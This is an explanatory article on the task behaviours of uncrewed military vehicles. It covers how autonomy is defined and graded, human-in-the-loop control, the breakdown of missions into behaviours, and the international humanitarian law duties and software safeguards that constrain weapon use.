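# Task behaviours of uncrewed military systems, from moving and engaging to requesting guidance and self-sacrifice

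## What a task behaviour is, and what autonomy means here

An uncrewed military system consists of an air, land or sea vehicle with no one aboard, its control station, and the links that connect it to its operators. Armed forces, defence laboratories and manufacturers describe what such a vehicle can do by itself as a set of task behaviours. A task behaviour is a named action, such as "loiter" or "track", that the vehicle carries out without step-by-step human control. Various bodies have published partial lists of these behaviours, but none is the official standard. For any listed behaviour, one can ask what a human decided beforehand, what the machine determined while it ran, and who is accountable for the result.

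A hypothetical patrol shows how task behaviours combine. A crew at an airfield sends an armed uncrewed aircraft to watch a coast road for two hours. The aircraft takes off by itself and flies to the road through a series of map points (waypoint navigation). It then flies back and forth while its camera scans the ground (search). The image software picks out a truck that resembles a description the crew loaded that morning. The camera stays on the truck (track) while the aircraft circles at a distance (loiter) and sends the crew a message asking whether to keep following (request for guidance). An officer looks at the pictures, sees farm workers, and orders the search to resume. Twenty minutes later the radio link fails. The aircraft waits a few minutes in case contact comes back, then flies home (lost-link behaviour) and lands.

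| Behaviour | What the crew fixed before take-off | What the software settled in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint navigation | The map points and height limits | The flight path between the points |
| Search | The stretch of road and the description of the truck | Where to point the camera and which objects to report |
| Track and loiter | The minimum distance to keep | How to circle so that the truck stayed in view |
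| Request for guidance | Which findings call for a query | When a finding met that test |
| Lost-link return | The waiting time and the route home | When to turn back, and how to correct for wind |
| Weapon release | That only the officer could order it | Nothing |

The patrol is imaginary, but much of its technology is old. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) lists automated take-off and landing, waypoint navigation, path planning and automatic return after a lost link as proven capabilities that the Pentagon was not using enough. A Defense Science Board task force, made up of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, wrote the report.

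### Remote control, automation, autonomy

"Uncrewed" only means that nobody is on board. Many people may still be working on the ground, and the task force found that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol by uncrewed aircraft. In the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, a committee reserved "uncrewed" for vehicles that humans control fully from a distance, and used "autonomous" for machines that operate without human intervention. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for British legislators from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, uses "uncrewed" for both. The broader usage is more practical, because the aircraft over the coast road would fall into both Australian categories in a single flight.

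Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle or operates one of its instruments moment by moment over a link. An automated system performs specific tasks within limits that people have set. There is little dispute about either definition, but writers on autonomy regularly begin by admitting that it has no universally accepted definition.

Strict definitions of autonomy require something like independent choice. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose definition the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology follows, defines an autonomous system as one that uses artificial intelligence to determine its own course of action. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the US research organisation CNA, required that a system compose and select among alternative courses of action, and that it respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. By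 that standard, flying home after losing the link is automation, however well the aircraft flies, because the crew foresaw the situation and chose the response. Ilachinski described systems that are autonomous in his sense as still to come.

Looser definitions include much more. Jeffrey Caton, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the U.S. Army War College, counted cruise control and aircraft autopilots as everyday machine autonomy. The Defense Science Board defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing, and it counted any capability that people delegate to the machine. It used such a broad definition because neither cleverness nor initiative separates autonomous functions from the rest. Planning software can produce better plans than a human does without seeming to take any initiative,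 while a system that monitors a vehicle's health may reroute signals on its own initiative without finding the best solution.

The looser usage works better for describing behaviours because one can check whether people have delegated an action, whereas judging whether a system "makes its own decisions" depends a good deal on how one reads the software. The strict usage does highlight a real difficulty with testing. Testers can rehearse a planned return flight many times but not every response to unforeseen circumstances, and Ilachinski argued that such a system has too many possible states to test exhaustively.

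Neither usage implies a machine without limits. The task force cited the economist Herbert Simon's principle of bounded rationality, according to which a program's information, computation time and algorithms limit what it can do. The designers therefore determine how independent a vehicle can be.

### Autonomy belongs to a function

The task force spoke of autonomy in "a particular action", and that choice matters more than the rest of the definition's wording because a vehicle performs many actions at once. The aircraft over the coast road navigated alone but could not fire without the officer, so "an autonomous drone" and "a remotely controlled drone" would each describe only part of its behaviour.

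Official language has not always allowed for an aircraft that performs some tasks autonomously and others under remote control. Caton's U.S. Army War College paper quotes a Pentagon rule under which an uncrewed aircraft is either remotely controlled or autonomous, never both. He objected that an operator may steer a sensor by remote control while the aircraft flies on autopilot. This arrangement is ordinary, but the rule provides no sensible way to classify the aircraft.

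The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022) gives the example of a car whose parking-assist system may be autonomous without making the car autonomous. The whole platform is autonomous only if every sub-system is autonomous and an autonomous supervisory system controls them all, so that the car itself determines when to use its parking function.

One example is the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing Australia built with the Royal Australian Air Force to fly alongside crewed aircraft. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told an Australian parliamentary committee in November 2025 that it had flown more than 100 times and could move autonomously. He still called it semi-autonomous because "we always have a person in control of it". The two statements are compatible because they describe different functions. The aircraft can carry out its own movements while a person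 keeps authority over their purpose.

The separation matters most for weapons. As of 2022, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, armed forces did not let uncrewed offensive weapons make firing decisions without human authorisation, although the technology existed. Reported exceptions were rare and contested. People withheld the firing decision even from vehicles that could already search for, identify and track a target by themselves.

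### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's control over a machine's actions. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts without waiting for approval, but a person can watch and stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, a person can neither watch nor stop the action while it happens. Caton matched these phrases to controlled, supervised and fully autonomous operation, and reported a general consensus that autonomy is a variable relationship between a system and its operator rather than a fixed property of the system.

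The patrol involved all of these arrangements. The officer was in the loop for any use of the weapon and on the loop for the search, which the crew could have broken off at any time. When the radio failed, the crew was out of the loop for everything that followed, without any change to the aircraft's software.

"On the loop" is the least precise of the three phrases. A person can only stop an action if the link works, the display makes the situation clear, and there is time. Automatic air defences exist because they react to incoming missiles faster than a human operator can. An operator with a stop button can halt later shots but may well be too late to stop the first, so "on the loop" can describe anything from close supervision to a formality. None of the three phrases defines how much control is enough. "Meaningful human control" is a contested term for the degree of human understanding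 and influence that the use of force should require.

### Levels of autonomy, and the case against them

Engineers have long tried to turn these distinctions into a numbered scale. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan, who did early work for NASA on how people and computers share control. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes its ten steps. On the first, the operator does everything. On the second, the computer offers alternatives, on the third it narrows them down, and on the fourth it suggests one. On the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves (a human in the loop), and on the sixth the operator has a limited time to veto it (a human on the loop). On the seventh, the computer acts and then tells the operator. On the eighth it tells the operator only on request,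 and on the ninth only if the program determines that it should. On the tenth, it acts and ignores the operator entirely.

Other scales grade the vehicle by what it can do. On one that Atyabi and colleagues attribute to the researcher Clough, radio-controlled drones are at level 0 and vehicles that carry out a pre-planned mission are at level 1. The middle levels add the ability to handle faults and contingencies, and the upper levels are for several vehicles that cooperate.

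The survey also uses a thought experiment to test three published measures of autonomy, including Clough's. In it, an underwater vehicle must travel from one point to another through strong currents and obstacles, visiting two more points on the way. The survey scores a fully autonomous vehicle, a semi-autonomous one and one under complete human operation on each measure. None of the measures distinguished the vehicles properly. The Draper Laboratory's measure gave all three identical scores because it records which functions are present, regardless of whether a computer or a person on a good communications link supplies them. A hypothetical test scored by the people who devised it proves little about scales in general, but this one shows that a scale of functions can miss what readers usually want to learn from a level of autonomy, which is whether a person or a computer is doing the work.

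The Defense Science Board task force had already gone further in 2012. After reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy, it recommended that the department stop using the levels. Its main objection was that a single level for a whole vehicle over a whole mission describes nothing real. A mission consists of many functions that run at the same time and change as it proceeds, and people may delegate one function while keeping another, so a system can be at several levels at once.

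The task force also thought that planners had misread Sheridan. He meant his levels to describe how a human and a machine are interacting at a given time, but the armed services had turned them into a development roadmap, with each level a harder milestone than the last. That drew money and programming effort towards sophisticated machine functions and away from the interfaces that let an operator see what the machine is doing. The task force believed this had led to brittle designs that needed extra staff to make up for their shortcomings, and to needless fear of machines acting without limits.

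Instead of levels, it proposed examining each design in three ways. Designers should ask which person or computer performs each mental task at each rank, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander. They should also ask how that division shifts between the start, middle and end of a mission, and set out the trade-offs, for instance between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer fits.

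Much of this criticism is right, but it does not justify abandoning levels entirely. It counts against using a level to grade a machine, but a level can still describe one function at one time, which is the use the task force said Sheridan had intended. "The officer has ten seconds to veto", for example, is still a clear statement. The task force was also a little too reassuring when it wrote that humans supervise all autonomous systems at some level. After the link failed over the coast road, the only supervision was the limits that the crew had entered hours before.

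The Board's findings are only advisory, but the head of the Pentagon's research group on autonomy repeated both the definition and the three-part framework in a briefing, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015). Scales remain in use elsewhere, such as the British Ministry of Defence's spectrum of five levels, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous".

### The Australian Army's four levels

The Australian Army has also kept a scale of autonomy. It defines autonomy as "the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input", and grades systems on a four-level spectrum from the Australian Department of Defence's *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2020).

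| Level | Human role | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | Full control | Moves its parts on command, such as a steering wheel or brake |
| Automatic | Monitors and intervenes ("human in the loop") | Completes pre-programmed actions |
| Autonomic | Supervises the task ("human on the loop") | Interprets information to achieve individual tasks |
| Autonomous | Collaborates and relies ("human starts the loop") | Plans and achieves several tasks to reach a goal |

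The scale appears to be current. The Army's research centre presents Version 2.0, from August 2022, on its page for the Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems (RAS) Strategy*. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article by West, Keene and colleagues in the *Australian Army Journal*, draws on sources from 2025 and still cites it as the Army's strategy.

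Two features of the table can mislead. The Army's "in the loop" means that a person monitors and can step in, which most other writers would call "on the loop". A contract or an order that demands "a human in the loop" could therefore mean approval of every action to one reader and only monitoring, with the power to step in, to another. The second problem, which the American task force complained about, is that the Army's definition concerns a task while its spectrum concerns a platform. The aircraft over the coast road therefore needs several rows: automatic for take-off, autonomic for following the truck, and remotely operated for control of the weapon. The four levels are usable when applied to one behaviour at a time.

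### Behaviour, capability, mission, rule of engagement

A behaviour is also easy to confuse with larger things, especially a "capability", because that word has two meanings. The American task force used it for something a system can do, which is close to a behaviour. In Australian defence planning, a capability is everything that lets a force achieve an effect. The inputs West and colleagues list include personnel, collective training, facilities, supplies, industry and data, as well as equipment. Tracking a truck is a behaviour of an aircraft, while being able to watch a coast for a year is a surveillance capability of a force. The force can lose that capability through a shortage of mechanics, even if the software doesn't change.

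A mission is the overall purpose that the behaviours serve, such as finding out who is using the coast road. The same tracking behaviour would serve equally well in a sea rescue or before an air strike, so a behaviour's name is a poor guide to whether its use is harmless.

A rule of engagement is an order from a military or political authority to its personnel about when, where and how they may use force. Engineers can build part of it into a vehicle as a constraint, a condition that must hold before or while a task runs. Some rules are easy to convert. "No weapon release north of this line" can be written as coordinates. "Fire only in response to a hostile act" is harder to convert because someone must first decide what counts as hostile and how a sensor would recognise it. The software then applies that person's interpretation of the rule.

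### Three duties in attack

International humanitarian law limits how parties may fight and takes precedence over any rule of engagement. The Parliament of Australia committee includes distinction, proportionality and precaution among the law's key principles, and all three affect what a task behaviour may involve.

- **Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
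- **Proportionality** forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions in attack** require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

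These duties require different things of a machine. A camera and a classifier can supply evidence for distinction, as they did with the truck, but only an officer noticed the farm workers. Proportionality requires a forecast of harm and a judgement of the attack's military value, which no sensor measures. The duty to cancel continues after the order to attack, so it matters whether a person or an onboard system can still call off the attack once it is under way.

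## How a mission is broken down into behaviours

An aircrew would understand the order "Watch the coast road for two hours", but no single action in an aircraft's software corresponds to it. Someone has to break the order down into tasks such as navigation, search and tracking, specify what follows each one, and plan for failures. Engineers have proposed several schemes for this, which differ mainly in how much detail people specify and how much they leave to the software.

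### Tasks passed down a chain of command

One scheme borrows the army's own hierarchy. It came out of work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Army Research Laboratory. According to *Intelligent Control and Tactical Behavior Development* (Albus and Barbera), NIST developed ways in the early 1990s for a vehicle to drive back along a route that a person had driven by remote control. Carrying out an order takes many behaviours of this kind, and *4-D/RCS* (Albus, 1997) proposed a structure for designing, building and testing the controllers of uncrewed ground vehicles. RCS stands for "real-time control system", and the four dimensions are space plus time.

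Albus's *4-D/RCS Reference Model Architecture for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* describes a hierarchy of computing nodes. Each node processes sensor data, keeps a model of the world, evaluates possible results, and generates behaviour. It receives a task from above and breaks it into smaller tasks for the nodes below.

Suppose a platoon of robotic vehicles has orders to watch the coast road. The platoon's node assigns each vehicle a stretch of the road. The node for one vehicle divides that task into driving to a ridge and then observing. A lower node plans the path to the ridge, and the nodes at the bottom control the steering, brakes and camera mount. Higher nodes plan further ahead and in less detail. Each node also compares the result with its goal, so if a fallen tree blocks the track, the path-planning node can find another route without changing the platoon's plan.

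The same breakdown helps engineers work out what a vehicle needs. *Collaborative Tactical Behaviors for Autonomous Ground* (Albus, Barbera and colleagues, 2006) uses it to derive detailed requirements for perception, stored knowledge and decision-making from military tactics. If a tactic requires a vehicle to stop just short of a crest, for example, its sensors have to be able to detect a crest. 4D/RCS describes how to organise control software. It doesn't tell a commander which behaviours are available or which of them need permission.

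### Missions, tactics and plays

Designers of drone swarms have mostly worked up from the rules that each drone follows. The resulting swarms could fly, but commanding them took a skilled programmer. Kathleen Giles, an engineer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, encountered this problem in 2017 as a mission commander in a swarm contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The engagements ended quickly, and teams gained an advantage if they had linked several behaviours in advance, to run when the opponent took a specific action.

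*A mission‐based architecture for swarm unmanned systems* (Giles and Giammarco, 2019) starts from the mission instead and divides it into phases, tactics, plays and algorithms. The scheme is for swarms of at least 20 similar aircraft, but its levels also fit the single aircraft over the coast road.

| Level | Meaning | On the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The overall task and its purpose | Surveillance of the road |
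| Phase | A period within the mission | On station, between arriving and leaving |
| Tactic | An arrangement of vehicles for a specific task | Efficient search, then Track |
| Play | A manoeuvre or setting, with triggers and time limits | Sensors on, Ladder pattern, Follow target |
| Algorithm | A step-by-step computing procedure | Path planning |

Giles's catalogue has 16 tactics built from 27 plays. The operator works with tactics and adjusts the plays through parameters such as altitude, the size of the search area or the distance to keep from a target, while programmers handle the algorithms. This division is meant to make the tactics reusable. A sea rescue, a hunt for smugglers and an anti-submarine patrol all involve searching for something and tracking it, so the same tactics should serve all three. One of Giles's criteria for success was that an aviator with operational experience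 could put together a mission plan.

Breaking tactics into plays also makes it easier to see small but important differences between them. In the tactic called Deter, the swarm flies to an area and circles there with its sensors running, to discourage an enemy from operating nearby. Defend can consist of the same flight with one more play, Weapon armed. Someone reading the plan would see this difference, which an observer on the ground might miss, and could remove the extra play if the rules of engagement did not allow armed aircraft. For the Attack tactic, designers can make human authorisation a required input, although the scheme doesn't oblige them to.

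Giles's models leave out faults, errors and failsafe modes, which is their biggest omission. Giles assumed that an aircraft in trouble would follow its own emergency logic. That is reasonable in a study of how to organise tactics, but an operational plan must specify what happens when a search finds nothing or a camera stops working.

A related scheme from DARPA's OFFSET programme has three levels: tactics, primitives and algorithms. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which presents swarm software maintained by Northrop Grumman and the US government, adopts those levels and traces both schemes to swarm experiments at the Naval Postgraduate School. The levels of the two schemes match much more closely than their names do. For example, a primitive is roughly what Giles calls a play and what most roboticists call a behaviour.

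### Finite state machines

A common way of writing down what follows what is a finite state machine. It has a fixed number of states and is in exactly one of them at any time. When an event occurs, the current state and the event together determine the next state. A much simplified machine for the coast road might look like this:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Camera finds a matching truck | Track |
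| Search | Fuel runs low | Return |
| Track | Truck disappears | Search |
| Track | Crew orders the search to resume | Search |
| Track | Fuel runs low | Return |
| Return | Aircraft lands | Stop |

An advantage of this approach is that people can check it. Three working states and five kinds of event make 15 combinations, of which the table covers only six. A reviewer can check whether each of the other nine is impossible, harmless or an oversight. If the designer adds a lost radio link as a sixth event, there are three more combinations to consider, because losing the link while tracking a truck may require a different response from losing it on the way home.

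The table also shows the weakness. When the officer sees that the truck belongs to farm workers and orders the search to resume, the machine returns to the same Search state as before, with no record that anyone has cleared the truck. The camera may find it again a minute later, and the aircraft will then start following the same farmers. The designer can fix this with a list of cleared vehicles or an extra state, but each addition gives the reviewer more to check.

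The Naval Postgraduate School adopted finite state machines after trying a more ambitious approach. Its first robot submarine, *Phoenix*, went to sea in the mid-1990s with software meant to replace a submarine commander's reasoning, written in the logic programming language Prolog. The software worked well in those tests, but *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) reports that the researchers came to accept that nobody could, in general, formally prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. They also realised that finite states were enough for every mission they actually expected to run. With the next vehicle, *Aries*, they checked all the possible outcomes and showed that its missions were correctly programmed, meaning that the missions did what the researchers had intended, whether or not those intentions were good.

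### Three outcomes for every goal

The Naval Postgraduate School writes such missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, or AVCL. Davis's *Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL)* says the language is needed because each type of vehicle has its own data format and planning software, so different vehicles cannot coordinate properly. With AVCL, a planner writes a mission once, in structured text, and software converts it to and from the commands of particular vehicles. The school says the language is clear because its terms closely match those that naval officers already use.

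An AVCL mission is a set of goals, each of which ends in success, failure or exception. If the launch succeeds, for example, the vehicle goes on to the next phase. If it fails, the vehicle enters a phase for troubleshooting or recovery, and an exception leads to a phase for holding position or awaiting instructions. Slides from the Naval Postgraduate School say that a robot must report these results to be used at all, because people cannot confidently give tasks to a machine that can't report whether it has succeeded.

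The researchers started with success and failure, then added the exception in the 2010s, when they began to plan for larger and more powerful robots that would need ethical constraints in their software. A vehicle can be on course to reach its goal but about to break a constraint, such as staying out of a rescue ship's way. Neither "success" nor "failure" describes that situation well, and the exception lets the planner handle it separately.

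Planners do not have to specify all three branches for every goal. In the diagrams of several naval missions in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), every goal except a final one must have a success branch, but the failure and exception branches have defaults. If the planner specifies no failure branch, failure leads to the same place as success. If there is no exception branch, an exception leads to a general exception state or else follows the failure branch.

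The failure rule is sensible for routine steps but risky for others. A drone that fails to send a position report should carry on following the lifeboat. But if a planner forgets a failure branch for a step such as "confirm that we have authority to proceed", the vehicle will carry on as if the step had worked. That would be a serious mistake, yet the mission would still be complete and valid under the notation's rules. Sending any unspecified failure to a holding state would be safer but would cause many needless halts.

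### Sailor Overboard

The school's standard example is a rescue. A sailor has fallen from a ship, and an uncrewed aircraft or boat helps the crew to find the person and keep them in sight. Brutzman and McGhee's second version of the mission, from November 2019, has eight phases:

1. Deploy and launch.
2. Go directly to the sailor's best-known location.
3. Search for the sailor and mark the position.
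4. Track the sailor until safe, without interfering with the rescue.
5. Proceed to recovery.
6. Halt and prepare for recovery (final success).
7. Halt and deploy a recovery beacon (final failure).
8. Halt and await further orders (final exception).

If all goes well, the aircraft launches, finds the sailor at the expected spot, possibly without having to search, watches until the ship's boat has the sailor aboard, and then goes to be picked up.

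If the sailor has drifted from where the crew expected, phase 2 fails even though nothing has broken, and the sensible next step is the search in phase 3. The planner can set a search pattern beforehand and supply an estimate of the currents. If the search succeeds, tracking begins. In an earlier version of the mission, from August 2019, Brutzman and McGhee included a step for a failed search, in which the robot would log and report everything about it so the crew would know where not to look again.

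The August version has a branch for losing contact with the sailor during tracking. A camera loses a swimmer in the same way whether a wave has hidden them for a moment or they have gone under, and the state machine treats both as one event. Returning to the search is the natural response, but the aircraft should also report the loss at once, because the sailor may have gone under and only the crew can tell how urgent that possibility is.

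Faults in the robot itself are handled separately. In the August version, the robot runs a diagnosis, reports the problem and awaits instructions. The later version distinguishes a vehicle that can no longer operate, which deploys a beacon so the crew can find it, from one that has met an unexpected problem and may still be useful. The crew may also order the aircraft back at any time.

The hardest word to define in the mission is "safe", in Phase 4. The aircraft tracks the sailor until the recovery is complete, so it needs either a message from the ship or some way of recognising a completed rescue. A crew member reading the plan would probably fill in this detail without noticing, but an engineer has to specify it before launch.

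The evidence for the design is limited. By 2020, Brutzman and colleagues had demonstrated the eight phases in a simulation, written in two programming languages, that people worked through interactively. The simulation tests the order of the phases well, but it doesn't test whether a camera can find a person's head among waves.

### A shared format for orders

Different countries' armed forces have command systems that store orders in different ways, which is a larger version of the problem AVCL is meant to solve. C2SIM provides a common format for orders and reports that command systems, simulations and robotic vehicles can all use. It is a standard from the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, and NATO research groups helped to develop and test it. An order specifies which unit is to do what, where and when, and reports use the same vocabulary.

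C2SIM builds that vocabulary on an ontology, a formal description of terms and their relationships, which users can extend for particular kinds of operation. It addresses a different part of the problem from 4D/RCS or Giles's catalogue, because it conveys tasks between systems but leaves the behaviour that carries them out to each vehicle's designers. Drones from two countries may both correctly interpret an order to observe a bridge, but one may then circle at a distance while the other lands on a roof.

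### Three lists compared

Armies, researchers and companies have all produced lists of behaviours, which differ partly because each group had different needs. In *From the laboratory to the soldier*, Knichel and Bruemmer (2008) report four general categories from the US Army: ground and air mobility, tactical missions, teaming between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and the interface between soldier and robot. They also name a few specific requirements, including a Sentinel behaviour and obstacle avoidance, and describe a mine-detection experiment.

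Autonodyne, a supplier of control software for air, land and sea vehicles, names 44 behaviours in its list *Autonomy Behaviors*, which it describes as still in progress. These are the company's terms for its own product, and no armed force has to use them. In the table below, a dash means the list has no named item for the purpose. The Army's categories are so broad that some could cover an action without naming it.

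| Purpose | US Army, 2008 | Giles's tactics and plays | Autonodyne's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Ground/air mobility; obstacle avoidance | Transit to waypoint | Fly Over That; Path Plan |
| Searching and watching | Sentinel | Efficient search; Monitor | Surveil/Survey; Observe; Sentinel |
| Following a target | – | Track; Follow target | Track |
| Relaying communications | – | Communication relay | Comm Relay |
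| Attacking | – | Attack; Air combat maneuvers | Strike; Impact; OCA (offensive counter-air) |
| Assessing damage after an attack | – | Battle damage assessment | – |
| Jamming | – | Jam; Harass | – |
| Avoiding attack | – | Evade | Greased Pig/Dither |
| Carrying supplies or other vehicles | – | – | Deliver; Marsupial; Spawn |
| Grouping and regrouping | – | Divide; Amass | Lasso; Rejoin; Morphing Swarm |
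| Deliberate self-destruction | – | – | Sacrifice |
| Dealing with a human operator | Soldier–robot interface; scaled levels of control | – | – |

Only Autonodyne's list includes sacrifice, in which the vehicle deliberately takes a path to hit a chosen object or vehicle. The company classes it as a swarm behaviour, not an offensive one. Giles's scheme has no action called "sacrifice", but it does allow for expendable aircraft. If nobody plans to recover them, the mission has no phases for flying home or for work after landing.

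Brutzman and McGhee include "Request guidance" as a goal in their mission for following a lifeboat. Asking a human for guidance is not a named item in Autonodyne's list or among Giles's tactics and plays. The Army's interface category shows that its planners considered dealings with the operator, but this is a category rather than a specific behaviour. Giles's Attack can require authorisation, and Autonodyne lets an operator approve or reject a plan, but in both cases the designers treat the human decision as a condition on another action. If asking is a goal of its own, the planner has to specify how long the vehicle waits and what it does if nobody answers.

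The same name can also refer to different behaviours. In Giles's catalogue, Monitor means listening for radio traffic and radar or watching an area with cameras, while Autonodyne uses it for counting things, such as vehicles crossing a bridge, without storing any details about them. Defend involves armed weapons in Giles's list, but in Autonodyne's it puts vehicles into a formation, such as a wall between a valuable asset and a threat. A single command can also produce different movements in different vehicles. Autonodyne's Freeze makes a ground robot stand still but makes a fixed-wing aircraft circle, because the aircraft has to keep flying to stay up. If a plan ended with "halt and await further orders", "halt" would also have to be translated into circling for a fixed-wing aircraft.

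The items also vary greatly in size. Autonodyne lists Hover, one simple manoeuvre, beside an air-combat role that contains several plays. This hardly matters for a menu on an operator's screen, but it matters to anyone who wants to approve behaviours one at a time, because permission to conduct offensive air combat covers far more than permission to hover.

### When sound parts conflict

Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School argue that when missions are built from well-defined parts, validation can give commanders confidence that remote systems will do what they are told and will not do what they are forbidden to do. This matters most for vehicles that are out of contact. The school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* deals with undersea vehicles that must keep to a commander's intent for long periods at a great distance.

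The school requires that operators understand the high-level flow of the mission, that both operators and vehicles be able to interpret the mission description, and that the description consist entirely of trusted behaviours and constraints. If all three requirements are met, the school argues, people can understand the mission well enough to control its outcome.

Orders are checked in stages. Software first confirms that an order follows the rules of the format, much as a spellchecker confirms that words exist. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues acknowledge in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems* that this is not enough, so the school also translates orders into an ontology and tests whether they are coherent, unambiguous and free of internal contradictions. The last stage is simulation.

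These checks are worthwhile, and they would catch an order that sent a vehicle into an area the same order prohibited. The third requirement is the difficult one, because behaviours that can each be trusted alone cannot necessarily be trusted in combination. Suppose three aircraft are over the coast road. Two watch the road from behind a hill, and the third circles higher up and relays their signals to the crew. All three are designed to fly home when fuel runs low or when the link fails, and both behaviours are well tested. The relay aircraft runs low on fuel and leaves. The other two lose their link, so they leave as well, with their tanks half full. Nobody is left watching the road, although every behaviour worked as its designers intended and no order contradicted another.

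Going through every outcome, as the school did for *Aries*, becomes much harder with several vehicles. The Sailor Overboard diagram allows multiple aircraft to work in parallel, each following the same eight phases. Two aircraft can be in 64 combinations of phases, and ten can be in 8¹⁰, or more than a billion. Many of these combinations are equivalent or impossible, and software can search far more of them than a person can. But the diagram has no phase that deals with the other aircraft, and several of them will head directly for the same best-known location, so something outside the mission plan has to keep them apart.

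Conflicts can also arise within a single tactic. Giles's Evade includes one play that switches off radar and other active sensors, which makes the swarm harder to detect, and another that jams the enemy's radar by sending out strong signals. A check on terminology would find no contradiction, since a jammer is not a sensor. The combination may be deliberate, with jamming held back until the enemy has already seen the swarm. Whether it makes sense depends on timing, which a list of components doesn't show.

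One way to handle competing behaviours is to let them vote. Benjamin (2026), in *A Deeper Dive Into Behaviors*, a lecture for an MIT course on marine robots, covers behaviours such as following waypoints, loitering, keeping station and avoiding obstacles. A robot often has to run several of these at once. In a voting system, each behaviour gives a score to every possible course. The software multiplies the scores by weights that a person has chosen, adds them up and picks the course with the highest total. Suppose a boat has an obstacle ahead:

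| Course | Waypoint score | Avoidance score | Total, equal weights | Total, avoidance × 2 | Total, avoidance × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 | **10** |
| Slightly left | 7 | 6 | **13** | 19 | 8.2 |
| Hard left | 2 | 10 | 12 | **22** | 4 |

With equal weights, the boat turns slightly left. If avoidance counts double, it turns hard left. If avoidance counts for only a fifth, going straight on scores highest, and the boat heads into the obstacle. The two behaviours are the same in all three cases, so the weights alone determine whether the boat collides. That is a good reason to make the most important limits absolute, so that the software discards forbidden courses before it scores the rest.

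The school's diagrams include an example of a bad combination of behaviours. An enemy hides devices on a hospital ship that imitate a warship's electronic signals, hoping to provoke an attack on it. In one version of the defending swarm's mission, the crew sets a threshold for responding and activates the swarm, which detects signals above the threshold, moves towards the source and attacks. Each step works as planned, but the swarm commits a war crime by attacking a hospital ship. The second version has the same first four steps, then adds two more: identifying the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and asking a human to confirm the counterattack. The attack does not go ahead, and the defenders search for intruders instead.

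Brutzman and colleagues present the comparison as an argument for their method, and it does show that a readable plan lets people find a missing step. But someone still has to notice that the step is missing. Both versions are orderly sequences of understandable actions, and nothing in the grammar of the first would reveal that a ship might be transmitting false signals. Identification can also be wrong. In the school's mission against pirates, the vehicle classifies boats by their behaviour or by matching signals and images. The school distrusts statistical pattern recognition at the highest level of mission control, but when the mission branches on a classification, an error lower down can still send it down the wrong branch.

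### Plans that software assembles

In all these schemes, a person chooses the behaviours and puts them in order. Suppliers and researchers have started to hand part of that job to software. Autonodyne says its software has begun to link behaviours automatically, working out possible courses of action and suggesting a sequence. The operator can approve, change or reject the plan. If the operator does nothing, the plan goes ahead, whether the operator agrees with it or is busy with something else. This resembles the sixth step on Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts unless someone vetoes it.

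The US Navy has worked on an earlier stage of planning. Seapower's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025) gives the Navy's own account of a June 2025 demonstration of planning software at Patuxent River, Maryland. The software simulates combinations of drones, sensors and arrangements to find ones that meet the goals of a mission at sea. People can examine its proposals before launch, so they have more time to object than they would if the plan changed in flight.

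Language models could take over the step before that, turning a spoken or written order into a list of named behaviours. An officer might say "stay with the truck, but keep well back", and the model would select Track and set a minimum distance. A catalogue helps by limiting the model's output to actions that engineers have already tested, but the model may still pick the wrong one. "Keep well back" doesn't specify a distance, and if there are two trucks on the road, a valid plan may follow the wrong truck. With learned policies, in which software acquires its choices through training, there may also be no written sequence for an officer to read.

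A common safeguard is to separate the part that proposes an action from the part that permits it. Before each step, a simpler program checks the proposed action against fixed rules, such as boundaries, minimum distances or a required authorisation, and blocks anything that breaks them. Researchers have built a prototype for weapons, called an ethical governor, that restricts lethal action to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues complained that earlier approaches to robot ethics either relied on very abstract artificial intelligence or were hard-wired into one robot, so nobody could repeat them on another. They wanted constraints that designers could define in general terms and use on many vehicles.

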